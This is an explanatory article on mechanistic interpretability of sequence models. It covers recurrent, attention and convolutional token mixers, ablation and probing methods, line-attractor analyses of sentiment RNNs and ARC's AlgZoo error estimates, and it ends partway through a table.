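# What Mechanistic Interpretability Shows About Recurrent States, Attention Weights and Convolutional Filters

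## How sequence models carry information along a sequence, and how their parts are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a large set of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training procedure sets their constants, called weights. People design that procedure but do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts its survey of the field from this gap. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and infer from the results which parts produce a given behaviour.

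A sequence model is a network that takes in an ordered series of items and computes an output at every position. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and each output is a probability for every possible next token. Much of the arithmetic treats each position separately, but predicting the next token usually requires information from earlier positions. The layers therefore also contain a token mixer, which moves information between positions by recurrence, attention or convolution.

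Researchers studied recurrent states, attention weights and convolutional filters before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden state of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the convolutional filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in its early layers. The transformer, introduced in 2017, made attention the dominant way to carry information along a sequence, and researchers soon began to plot attention weights and argue about whether the plots explained anything. Barez and colleagues treat all of this work as a precursor to current methods.

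### The three token mixers

Suppose for simplicity that the input at each position t is a single number x_t and the output a single number y_t. A linear recurrence carries a running number, the recurrent state s_t, from each position to the next:

s_t = a_t s_(t-1) + b_t x_t

y_t = c_t s_t

The factor a_t sets how much of the old state is kept, b_t scales the new input, and c_t scales the readout. The state is zero before the first token. Real models use an array of numbers instead of one, but the array stays the same size however long the text is. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) uses this form for state space models, the family that includes the Mamba language models.

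Attention has no running state. Each position computes three vectors from its input: a query, a key and a value. The score between position t and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at t with the key at j. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

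A_(t,j) = exp(q_t · k_j) / (sum over i ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_i))

y_t = sum over j ≤ t of A_(t,j) v_j

In practice, models also divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each vector before exponentiating. Each position uses the keys and values of all earlier positions, so memory grows with the length of the text and total computation grows with the square of that length.

A causal convolution slides one short list of weights, the filter, along the sequence:

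y_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_(t-1) + w_2 x_(t-2) + …

"Causal" means that the sum includes only the current input and earlier ones. The filter is the same at every position.

### One matrix of weights

These formulas look unlike each other, but each gives the output at a position as a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it. For attention and convolution this is plain from the definition. For the recurrence it takes some unrolling. With the state starting at zero, s_1 = b_1 x_1. Then s_2 = a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, and s_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3. An input enters once, through its own b, and every later step multiplies it by another a. The weight from position j to position t is therefore

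M_(t,j) = c_t (a_t … a_(j+1)) b_j

where the product in the middle is 1 if t = j. Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra*, build a general framework on this observation. They describe a mixer by a square matrix with one row for each receiving position and one column for each sending position, and compare mixers by the structure of their matrices.

A made-up example on three tokens shows the matrices side by side. Let the inputs be 4, 2 and 6.

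An example of the recurrence has inputs 4, 2 and 6, with a_2 = 0.5, a_3 = 0.8, b = 1, 1, 0.5 and c = 1, 1, 2 at the three positions. The states are 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.2, so the last output is 2 × 6.2 = 12.4. The unrolled weights into position 3 are 0.8, 1.6 and 1, and they give the same output, 0.8 × 4 + 1.6 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12.4.

In the attention example, the values equal the inputs, the keys are 1, 0 and 0, and the queries are 0, 0 and 1.1. At position 3 the scores are 1.1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 3, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The convolution example uses the filter w_0 = 0.5, w_1 = 1, w_2 = 0.25.

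| Mixer | Weight from j to t | Weights into position 2 (from 1, 2) | Weights into position 3 (from 1, 2, 3) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | c_t (a_t … a_(j+1)) b_j | 0.5, 1 | 0.8, 1.6, 1 | 4, 4, 12.4 |
| Attention | softmax of q_t · k_j | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Convolution | w_(t-j) | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 1, 0.5 | 2, 5, 6 |

The convolution gives the current token a weight of 0.5 and the previous token a weight of 1 wherever it is applied, because its weights depend only on distance. The recurrent weights follow a different pattern. The weights from positions 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 1 into position 2, and 0.8 and 1.6 into position 3, which is the same pair multiplied by 1.6. The pairs are proportional because anything position 3 receives from the first two positions must pass through the single number s_2. Dao and Gu prove more generally that if the state holds N numbers,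 any block of weights on or below the matrix's diagonal has rank at most N, meaning that its rows are combinations of at most N patterns. A fixed-size state saves computation but imposes this limit. The attention weights in the example are not proportional in this way (0.5 and 0.5 into position 2, 0.6 and 0.2 into position 3).

The mixers also differ in what stays fixed after training. A convolutional filter applies the same numbers to every text. In attention, training fixes only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the model computes the attention weights afresh for each text. A recurrence can use fixed weights or weights that depend on the input. If a, b and c are constants, the weight from j to t is c b a^(t−j), which depends only on distance, so the recurrence is a convolution with a very long filter. With a = 0.5 and b = c = 1, the filter is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and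 so on. Early state space models such as S4 used constants in this way. Mamba instead computes a_t, b_t and c_t from the current input, so a token can erase most of the state or leave it nearly unchanged.

Researchers can read what a fixed filter does from the trained weights once. An attention weight, or a decay factor in Mamba, describes how the model processes one particular text, so a general claim about it requires checking many texts. When a layer computes its matrix from the input, the layer as a whole is not a linear function of that input, even though its last step is a matrix multiplication.

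Linear attention combines features of attention and recurrence. It drops the softmax, so the weight is q_t · k_j and the output is the query applied to a running sum of key–value products, which is a recurrent state of fixed size. DeltaNet, a later variant, uses the delta rule, which corrects what the state already holds for a key instead of only adding to it. A recurrent model can also be written in a form close to attention. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) write out the weights of Mamba-2 and get the dot product of a reading vector at t with a writing vector at j, multiplied by a step size and by the decay in between. Apart from the step size and decay, this is a query matched against a key.

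Researchers have had to study older recurrent networks by other means. These networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, so their recurrence does not unroll into one matrix of weights.

### The residual stream

A language model stacks dozens of layers, and a mixer is only one part of a layer. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. In a standard transformer layer, the mixer computes an update from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds it to the vector at each position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, then adds an update of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector the name residual stream. After L layers, it is

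h_L = h_0 + sum over layers k of (mixer output_k + MLP output_k)

where h_0 is the embedding. If layer 2 adds a vector that marks a token as a surname, layer 20 can still read that mark, provided no layer in between has subtracted it.

Because the updates add up, an analyst can split the final vector into the contribution of each component. But layers rescale the stream before reading it, so the split is exact only if the analyst treats the scaling factors as fixed. A direction in the stream also seldom belongs to a single component, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, and their contributions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the ratio of neurons in the preceding layers to stream dimensions is about 100 to 1 halfway through a 50-layer transformer.

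Recurrent layers write to the stream in the same additive way, which makes it easy to build hybrids. According to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), a 24-layer version of the language model Qwen3.5 has 18 layers of Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention mixer, and 6 layers of softmax attention. Falcon-H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer and sums their outputs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) notes that hybrids usually have proportions like Qwen3.5's, with softmax attention in a minority of the layers.

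### A test task, and ways to test a component

Researchers often begin testing what a mixer contributes with a task simple enough that it is fairly clear what a solution requires. In associative recall, the network sees a list of key–value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and has to produce the matching value. Given A 2 C 3 F 9 and then C, the answer is 3. The pairing holds only within that sequence, so the network cannot store it in its weights and has to carry it from one position to another. Predicting ordinary text requires similar recall whenever a name or phrase recurs.

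Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small networks of seven architectures on this task, in one setting with 32 key-value pairs per sequence and 8,192 different symbols. They looked beyond accuracy because networks with the same score may solve recall in different ways. A network can bind each key to its value as the pairs go by and look up the result later, a two-step mechanism called induction, or it can fetch the value in a single layer at the end. Telling these mechanisms apart requires changing something inside the network.

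One family of tests measures the effect of a component by comparing two runs of the network. In the first, researchers run the network normally and measure a quantity such as the probability of the right answer. In the second, they replace the component's activation, let everything downstream recompute, and measure the same quantity again. The component's effect is the drop between the two measurements, which Barez and colleagues write as a difference. The tests vary in what they substitute for the original activation.

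Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs. If zeroing one attention head (one of several copies of the mixer that run in parallel within a layer) lowers the probability of "3" from 99% to 5%, the network was relying on that head. A null result is weaker evidence that the component was unused, because another component may take over when the first one is removed. If the component never produces zero in normal use, part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar value itself.

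Ablation can also mean removing a part before training. Arora and colleagues did this with the short convolution in Mamba, a filter over the current token and the three before it. Without it, the networks failed to learn associative recall at all. This is evidence about what the architecture can learn under those training conditions, but not about what a network trained with the convolution would lose if someone switched it off afterwards.

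An interchange intervention replaces an activation with one from the same network running on another input. The recall experiments paired a sequence with a copy in which the relevant key was corrupted, so that C 3 became, say, B 3 and the final C had no earlier C to match. For the widest attention network, this corruption cut the probability of the right answer from 100% to 4.8%. The experimenters then ran the corrupted sequence again and restored one activation from the intact run at the input to the second layer. Restoring the activation at the position of the value, 3, brought the probability back to 100%, while restoring the one at the final C left the probability at 4.3%. The information linking C to 3 was therefore at the position of the 3 by the start of the second layer, as expected if the network uses induction.

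The result is more specific than an ablation result because it locates the information at a particular layer and position, but it covers only one task and one kind of corruption. The evidence for larger models is usually less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

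A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations to predict some property of the input, without intervening on the network. Hoang and colleagues gave language models prompts with 35 key–value pairs and trained probes on the activation at the last token to predict which of 11 positions held the requested pair. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. At the best layer, the probes' accuracy averaged 94.2% for transformers, 65.0% for recurrent models and 99.0% for hybrids. The models also differ in training data and size, so the mixers may not account for the whole gap.

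High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In every model Hoang and colleagues tested, accuracy peaked before the output layer, which is consistent with some information being computed and then fading. A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlate of the property. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. If it is nearly as accurate on those, its success comes more from the classifier than from the network.

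### What a component does and what its activity stands for

Intervening on a component's activation shows which answers change and by how much, but doesn't by itself show what the activation represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains this distinction using philosophers' general terms for representations. The vehicle is the internal state, which has causes and effects within the system, and the content is the condition outside the system that the state represents. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both, so "a curve feature" may mean a neuron or the curve in the picture.

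In the recall experiment, the intervention establishes that an activation at the position of the 3 controls the answer, but not what the activation represents. Its content could be "the key here is C" or "the symbol just before this one was C", and both descriptions fit every sequence equally well because the key always comes directly before its value in this task. The mechanism would also be the same if the activation had no real content and were only a code that a later layer matches against another code.

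*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things people mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can use, and later stages may actually use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the output of the retina contains the information needed to recognise an object, but that information needs a good deal of further processing before it is easy to read out. A linear probe gives evidence about what information a state carries and in what format, while an intervention gives evidence about whether later stages use it.

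Even when a state meets every criterion, what it represents can remain unclear. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a scrap of texture, and correlation alone does not determine which. Correlation also does not account for misrepresentation. A person who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where they are, even though its states carry as much information about location as before. For this reason *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information about a property, the model uses that information,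 and the pattern can misrepresent.

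## Recurrent states as points moving through a low-dimensional space

Researchers can still study how the state moves in the older, nonlinear recurrent networks, even though these networks do not unroll into one matrix of weights. A state of N numbers is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the point moves once for each word the network reads. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of neural computation, traces the usual way of analysing these paths to David Sussillo and Omri Barak, who in 2013 applied the theory of dynamical systems (the mathematics of quantities that change by a repeated rule) to trained networks.

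### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Let h be the state, x the input and F the network's update:

h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t)

The analysis starts with a search for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that h* = F(h*, 0). Realistic networks have no formula for these points, so researchers take a state h that the network visited on real text and adjust it until the distance between h and F(h, 0) is close to zero. They then repeat the search from many other starting states. They usually also accept points where the state hardly moves over the length of a text.

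In a network whose state is a single number, the update might be h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1)), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The fixed points are 0 and roughly ±0.96. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles near 0.96. One that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The network therefore stores the sign of its starting state.

The next step is to linearise, which means replacing F near a fixed point by its slope. At 0.96 the slope is 0.17, so a small push away from the point shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each step. At 0 the slope is 2, and a small push doubles. In a larger network the slope is a matrix J, the Jacobian, which gives the change in each number of the new state per unit of change in each number of the old one. A second matrix, J_in, does the same for the input. With Δh as the displacement from the fixed point,

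Δh_t ≈ J Δh_(t-1) + J_in x_t

This is a linear recurrence, and it unrolls. An input from k steps ago contributes J^k J_in x to the current state.

The eigenvalues of J show how long such a contribution lasts. An eigenvector is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which J does so at each step. After k steps, a contribution along that direction has been multiplied by λ^k. Researchers often convert λ into a time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, which for a fading direction is the number of steps until about 37% of the contribution remains.

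| λ | Time constant in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 84% |

The network therefore retains a push for many steps along a direction whose eigenvalue is near 1, and loses it quickly if the eigenvalue is well below 1. If the size of λ exceeds 1, pushes grow and the fixed point is unstable in that direction. A fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others is called a saddle.

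Some networks have a line of fixed points, called a line attractor, with λ near 1 along the line and well below 1 across it. The state returns to the line after a disturbance but can rest anywhere along it, so its position can store a continuous quantity such as a running total.

### Adding up the words of a review

The simplest line attractor is a sum, s_t = s_(t-1) + v_t, where v_t is a score for the current word. Every value of s is a fixed point, because s does not change when v is zero. Suppose "awful" scores −2, "bad" −1, "the" 0, "good" 1 and "awesome" 2. If s starts at 0, the words "good the awesome bad" move it to 1, 1, 3 and then 2, and a positive final value means a positive review. The same words in any other order also end at 2.

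Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on real reviews worked much like this (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*). They trained four kinds of recurrent network to label reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. Three of the four kinds, including the LSTM and the GRU, have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the state each new word overwrites. Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

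Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in this network's states. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that ran in the same direction as the weights that read out the answer. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, while the average review has about 175 words. Positive words pushed the state one way along the slow direction, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Without input, the state stopped moving within a few steps, as expected for a line attractor.

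The linear description holds only locally. Its error was about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. Summing was also a likely solution from the start, because anything beyond it adds little accuracy on this task. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores order, scored 88.5% on IMDB film reviews, more than any of the four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, while the gated networks scored 95.1% to 95.8%, a gap that a pure sum cannot explain.

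### How "not" and "extremely" change the next word

Much of the gap comes from word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 percentage points, to nearly the level of the bag-of-words model. They first studied the effect in a toy language with the word scores used above and two modifiers. "Extremely" doubles the score of the next word, and "not" reverses the scores of the next four.

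A state of two numbers is enough to follow these rules. Let s be the sum and m a modifier value that is normally 0, with

s_t = s_(t-1) + (1 + m_(t-1)) v_t

"Extremely" sets m to 1 for one word, and "not" sets it to −2 for four words.

| Word | Score v | m before the word | s after the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| extremely | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 3 |
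| bad | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The modifiers do not change s, but they change how the state responds to the next word. In the trained networks, "not" and "extremely" likewise pushed the state off the line attractor rather than along it. While the state was off the line, the same word moved it by a different amount than it would have on the line.

To find modifiers in real text, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_in. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects, but so did less obvious words such as "zero" and "two", which matter before "stars". The displacements lay almost entirely in a plane (two directions accounted for 96.2% of their variance) and faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so on this account "not" should affect the next several words and then wear off.

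Two further tests support this account. Removing the state's component in this plane at every step disrupted the effect of modifiers but left the summing of word scores intact. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model by adding modifiers whose influence decays, along with extra weight for words at the start and end of a review. The model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. This is unusually good evidence for an account of a trained network, because the mechanism was rebuilt in a separate model and recovered most of the GRU's advantage.

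### More than two classes

A network can track which of two classes is ahead with a single number. It needs N − 1 numbers for N classes, because only the differences between the classes' scores matter. Kyle Aitken and colleagues found in 2021 that text classifiers often use that many dimensions. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) checked whether this holds for intent detection, in which a network sorts requests to a voice assistant by what the user wants, such as music or the weather forecast.

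Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents of about equal frequency, so the predicted number of dimensions is six. In networks with 20 hidden units, four dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance for the GRU and the ungated network, and five for the LSTM. The final states of the sentences formed seven compact clusters, and the output weights for each intent pointed toward the matching cluster.

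The fixed points did not match the intents one to one. A GRU with 16 units had only three stable points, along with four saddles. A request is a few words long and the network answers at the last word, so it can answer correctly without its state settling. Counting only the stable points would therefore have underestimated how many intents the network can tell apart.

The second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, 74% of which have the same intent, "flight". A GRU reached 93.7% accuracy overall but failed on rare intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguished two possible causes, a poorly separated cluster and output weights that point away from the cluster. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the output weights pointed away from it, and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy for one class, with a maximum of 1) was 0.40. Questions about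 aircraft types overlapped with other clusters, but their output weights pointed in the right direction, and the score was 0.71. The diagnosis is plausible but rests on correlations in small samples. Seven of the 16 intents had fewer than ten test questions, and the experimenters did not test whether realigning the output weights would remove the errors.

### Whether the task forces the mechanism

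*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that networks trained on the same task often have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, show that the task does not require that arrangement. One of their tasks presents two noisy signals and a cue, and the network has to keep a running total of the cued signal. They trained 40 networks in the ordinary way from different random starting weights, and every one formed two line attractors, one for each cue.

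They then trained another network with a penalty that increased the better its activity could predict that of an ordinary network. The new network also learned the task, but its state oscillated. Its fixed points were all unstable, and it did not use them to hold the total. In a second task, which requires remembering three bits, the penalty again produced a network without resting states for its memories. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce line attractors, but researchers have to look inside a given network to tell whether it has one, because its behaviour alone does not show this.

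### Jumps driven by noise

The fixed points of an ordinarily trained network sometimes explain very little. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a process that switches at random between a few hidden states and emits one of three symbols, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. The networks they analysed had 150 units and no gates, and received only random noise as input. Training compared the statistics of the output sequences with those of the target process.

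Without noise, the network's state always ran to the same fixed point, although one might expect a separate fixed point for each hidden state of the process. With noise, it circled in a closed orbit whose radius grew with the noise variance. For a process with two hidden states, the orbit had two slow regions, each favouring a different output symbol, and fast stretches between them. Linearising around the fixed point would have missed the orbit and its slow regions, so Torre and colleagues started many short runs from different points and measured how long each took to change its preferred symbol.

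They traced the jumps to two groups of three "kick neurons". In a slow region, the input to these neurons is well below their activation threshold. As the state drifts towards the edge of the region, the input approaches the threshold, and a little noise can then push it over. The three neurons in a group excite one another and inhibit the opposite group, which sends the state quickly to the other region. Larger groups of neurons accumulate the noise and pass it on to the kick neurons.

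Silencing the kick neurons stopped the jumps, as the account predicts, and the state stayed in its slow region for the 60 steps of the test. Blocking the noise from reaching the kick neurons had the same effect, and doubling the neurons' activity made the state overshoot. The same manipulations on neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups left the switching intact.

The networks had two slow regions whether the chain had three, four or five hidden states. They produced the intermediate output probabilities through the angle between the orbit and the output weights. Counting slow regions would therefore not reveal the number of hidden states.

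The method is still used on newer recurrent models. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) applied it to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state for 50 internal steps while attending to different parts of a picture. When the model's memory was frozen at one step, the state almost always converged to a single fixed point. In normal operation, the memory changes at every step, which moves the fixed point, and the state follows one step behind without coming to rest.

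### Storing order by size

A line attractor keeps a total but loses the order of the words, so it isn't enough for a network that has to repeat a sequence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Even the smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences without an error.

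The first hypothesis was that the final state has a separate set of directions for each position. If so, an interchange intervention that replaces the part for position 2 with the same part from another run should change only the second output symbol. The intervention worked in the largest networks but failed completely in the smallest. The mid-sized networks fitted a variant of the hypothesis in which the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols.

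The gates of a small network suggested another answer. They closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the code for A is (1, 0), the code for B is (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A B A gives

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest entry belongs to A, so the network outputs A. It then receives that output as its next input and can subtract A at scale 1, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B now has the largest entry, so the network outputs B. Subtracting B at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), and the last output is A. The sequence A A B would instead give (1.1, 0.01). Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

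If the account is right, adding the difference between two symbols' codes, scaled for a given position, should change the output only at that position. Csordás and colleagues learned the codes and scales from data and compared this edit with the other two. The numbers are the percentages of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
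| Separate directions per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The account also predicts that nobody can read the third symbol without first removing the first two. Linear probes and small neural network probes both failed to read the whole sequence from the 64-unit network at once, while decoders that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a state lacks the information.

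In the largest networks, the onion edit and the edit of separate directions both work, although they are based on different descriptions of the state. A successful intervention therefore does not show that its description is the only one that fits. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the gates of all these networks close in order, which would let an edit based on scale have the same effect as one based on direction.

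*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is not in doubt. Much research on causal abstraction also looks only for linear features and would miss an onion. It is unknown how common onions are. They appeared only in small networks and suit a task in which the network reads out its memory in a fixed order.

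In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM trained to repeat English words sound by sound. They isolated what each sound added to the network's state by subtracting the state before the sound from the state after it. These additions were smaller at later positions, as in an onion representation, but they also rotated, so the same sound pointed in increasingly different directions as its positions moved apart. Edits that shrank and rotated the code worked better than edits that only shrank it.

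### Where the names come from

The name "sentiment axis" comes from the researchers' knowledge of the task, not from the fixed points or eigenvalues. Maheswaranathan and colleagues sorted the states by the labels of the reviews and counted a word as positive or negative according to its weight in a separate bag-of-words classifier. With only the network's weights, and without knowing which word each input represents, an analyst could still find the line, its time constants and the inputs that push the state each way. Torre and colleagues point out that networks trained to judge the direction of motion also integrate their input along line attractors, and in those networks researchers describe position on the line in terms of motion.

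Even when the task is known, a position on the line could stand for the reviewer's opinion, the balance of positive and negative words so far, or the answer the network is about to give. These agree in most reviews, but in a sarcastic review the reviewer's opinion differs from the other two. We can say that the network has misrepresented that opinion only if we have already decided that the state represents it.

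How researchers label a feature can affect whether its representation looks linear. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as belonging to the player or the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

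## A small recurrent network read neuron by neuron

Fixed-point analysis describes how the whole state of a network moves. For a very small network, researchers can instead try to follow every weight and work out from the weights alone how often the network will be right. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a set of test cases for this called *AlgZoo*. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

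The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of n numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 1, 3, 2 the answer is position 3. A network with d neurons computes

h_t = ReLU(W_hh h_(t-1) + W_hi x_t), starting from h_0 = 0

logits = W_oh h_n

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logits are n scores, one for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The three weight matrices hold d² + d + nd numbers in total. ARC measures accuracy on lists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and for each size it also built a network by hand that does better than the trained one.

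| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

### An error rate derived from ten weights

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and the handmade network finds it by subtraction. After the first number, its two neurons, A and B, hold ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(−x_1), so A − B is x_1. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and ReLU(x_1 − x_2). The score for position 1 is A − B, and the score for position 2 is B − A. With inputs 3 and 1, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (0, 2), the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks position 2.

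The trained network has the same plan with less tidy weights. ARC first rescaled it. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive constant, and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the input weights can be set to exactly +1 and −1. If x_1 is positive, the neurons after the second number are then

A = ReLU(x_2 − p x_1) and B = ReLU(r x_1 − x_2)

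where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Let Δ be the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. It equals βB − αA for some positive numbers α and β, and it should be positive whenever x_1 is the larger input. Which formula applies depends on which neurons are above zero.

| Inputs (x_1 positive) | Active neurons | Δ | Sign of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_2 below p x_1 | B | β(r x_1 − x_2) | always correct |
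| x_2 between p x_1 and r x_1 | A and B | (αp + βr) x_1 − (α + β) x_2 | correct except very near x_1 = x_2 |
| x_2 above r x_1 | A | α(p x_1 − x_2) | always correct |

Negative values of x_1 give three more regions with the same pattern. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two middle regions, and it makes none there if the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 are equal. Training made the two coefficients equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

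The error rate follows from this by geometry. In each middle region, the network switches its answer along a line tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian away from x_1 = x_2, and it is wrong for inputs between that line and x_1 = x_2. The wedges of wrong answers in the two regions together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Independent normal inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the share of errors is 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

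### Explanation as an estimate

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, and treats a good one for a trained network as the explanation of why the network performs well. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) doesn't formally define "mechanistic", but describes it as deducing from a network's structure rather than generalising from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the outputs for those hundred inputs are known and there is no structural reason to think the others are similar.

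Guessing 10% for a network that chooses among ten positions is also a mechanistic estimate, but a poor one. ARC grades estimates by their error per unit of computation and by what it calls surprise accounting.

The first compares the estimate with random sampling. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Its accuracy is 95.3%, so an estimate from 100 random lists would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and one from 10,000 lists by about 0.2. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate for the same number of multiplications. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimate is always possible, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

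The advice could contain the answer, "95.3%", which would defeat the purpose. To prevent this, ARC requires the method to perform about as well as sampling, on average, across many related questions. For the small networks, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

Surprise accounting measures, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. A check with an even chance of coming out the other way adds one bit, and finding two numbers equal to within 1 part in 2^11 adds about 11 bits. ARC's count for the 10-parameter network follows.

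| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 |
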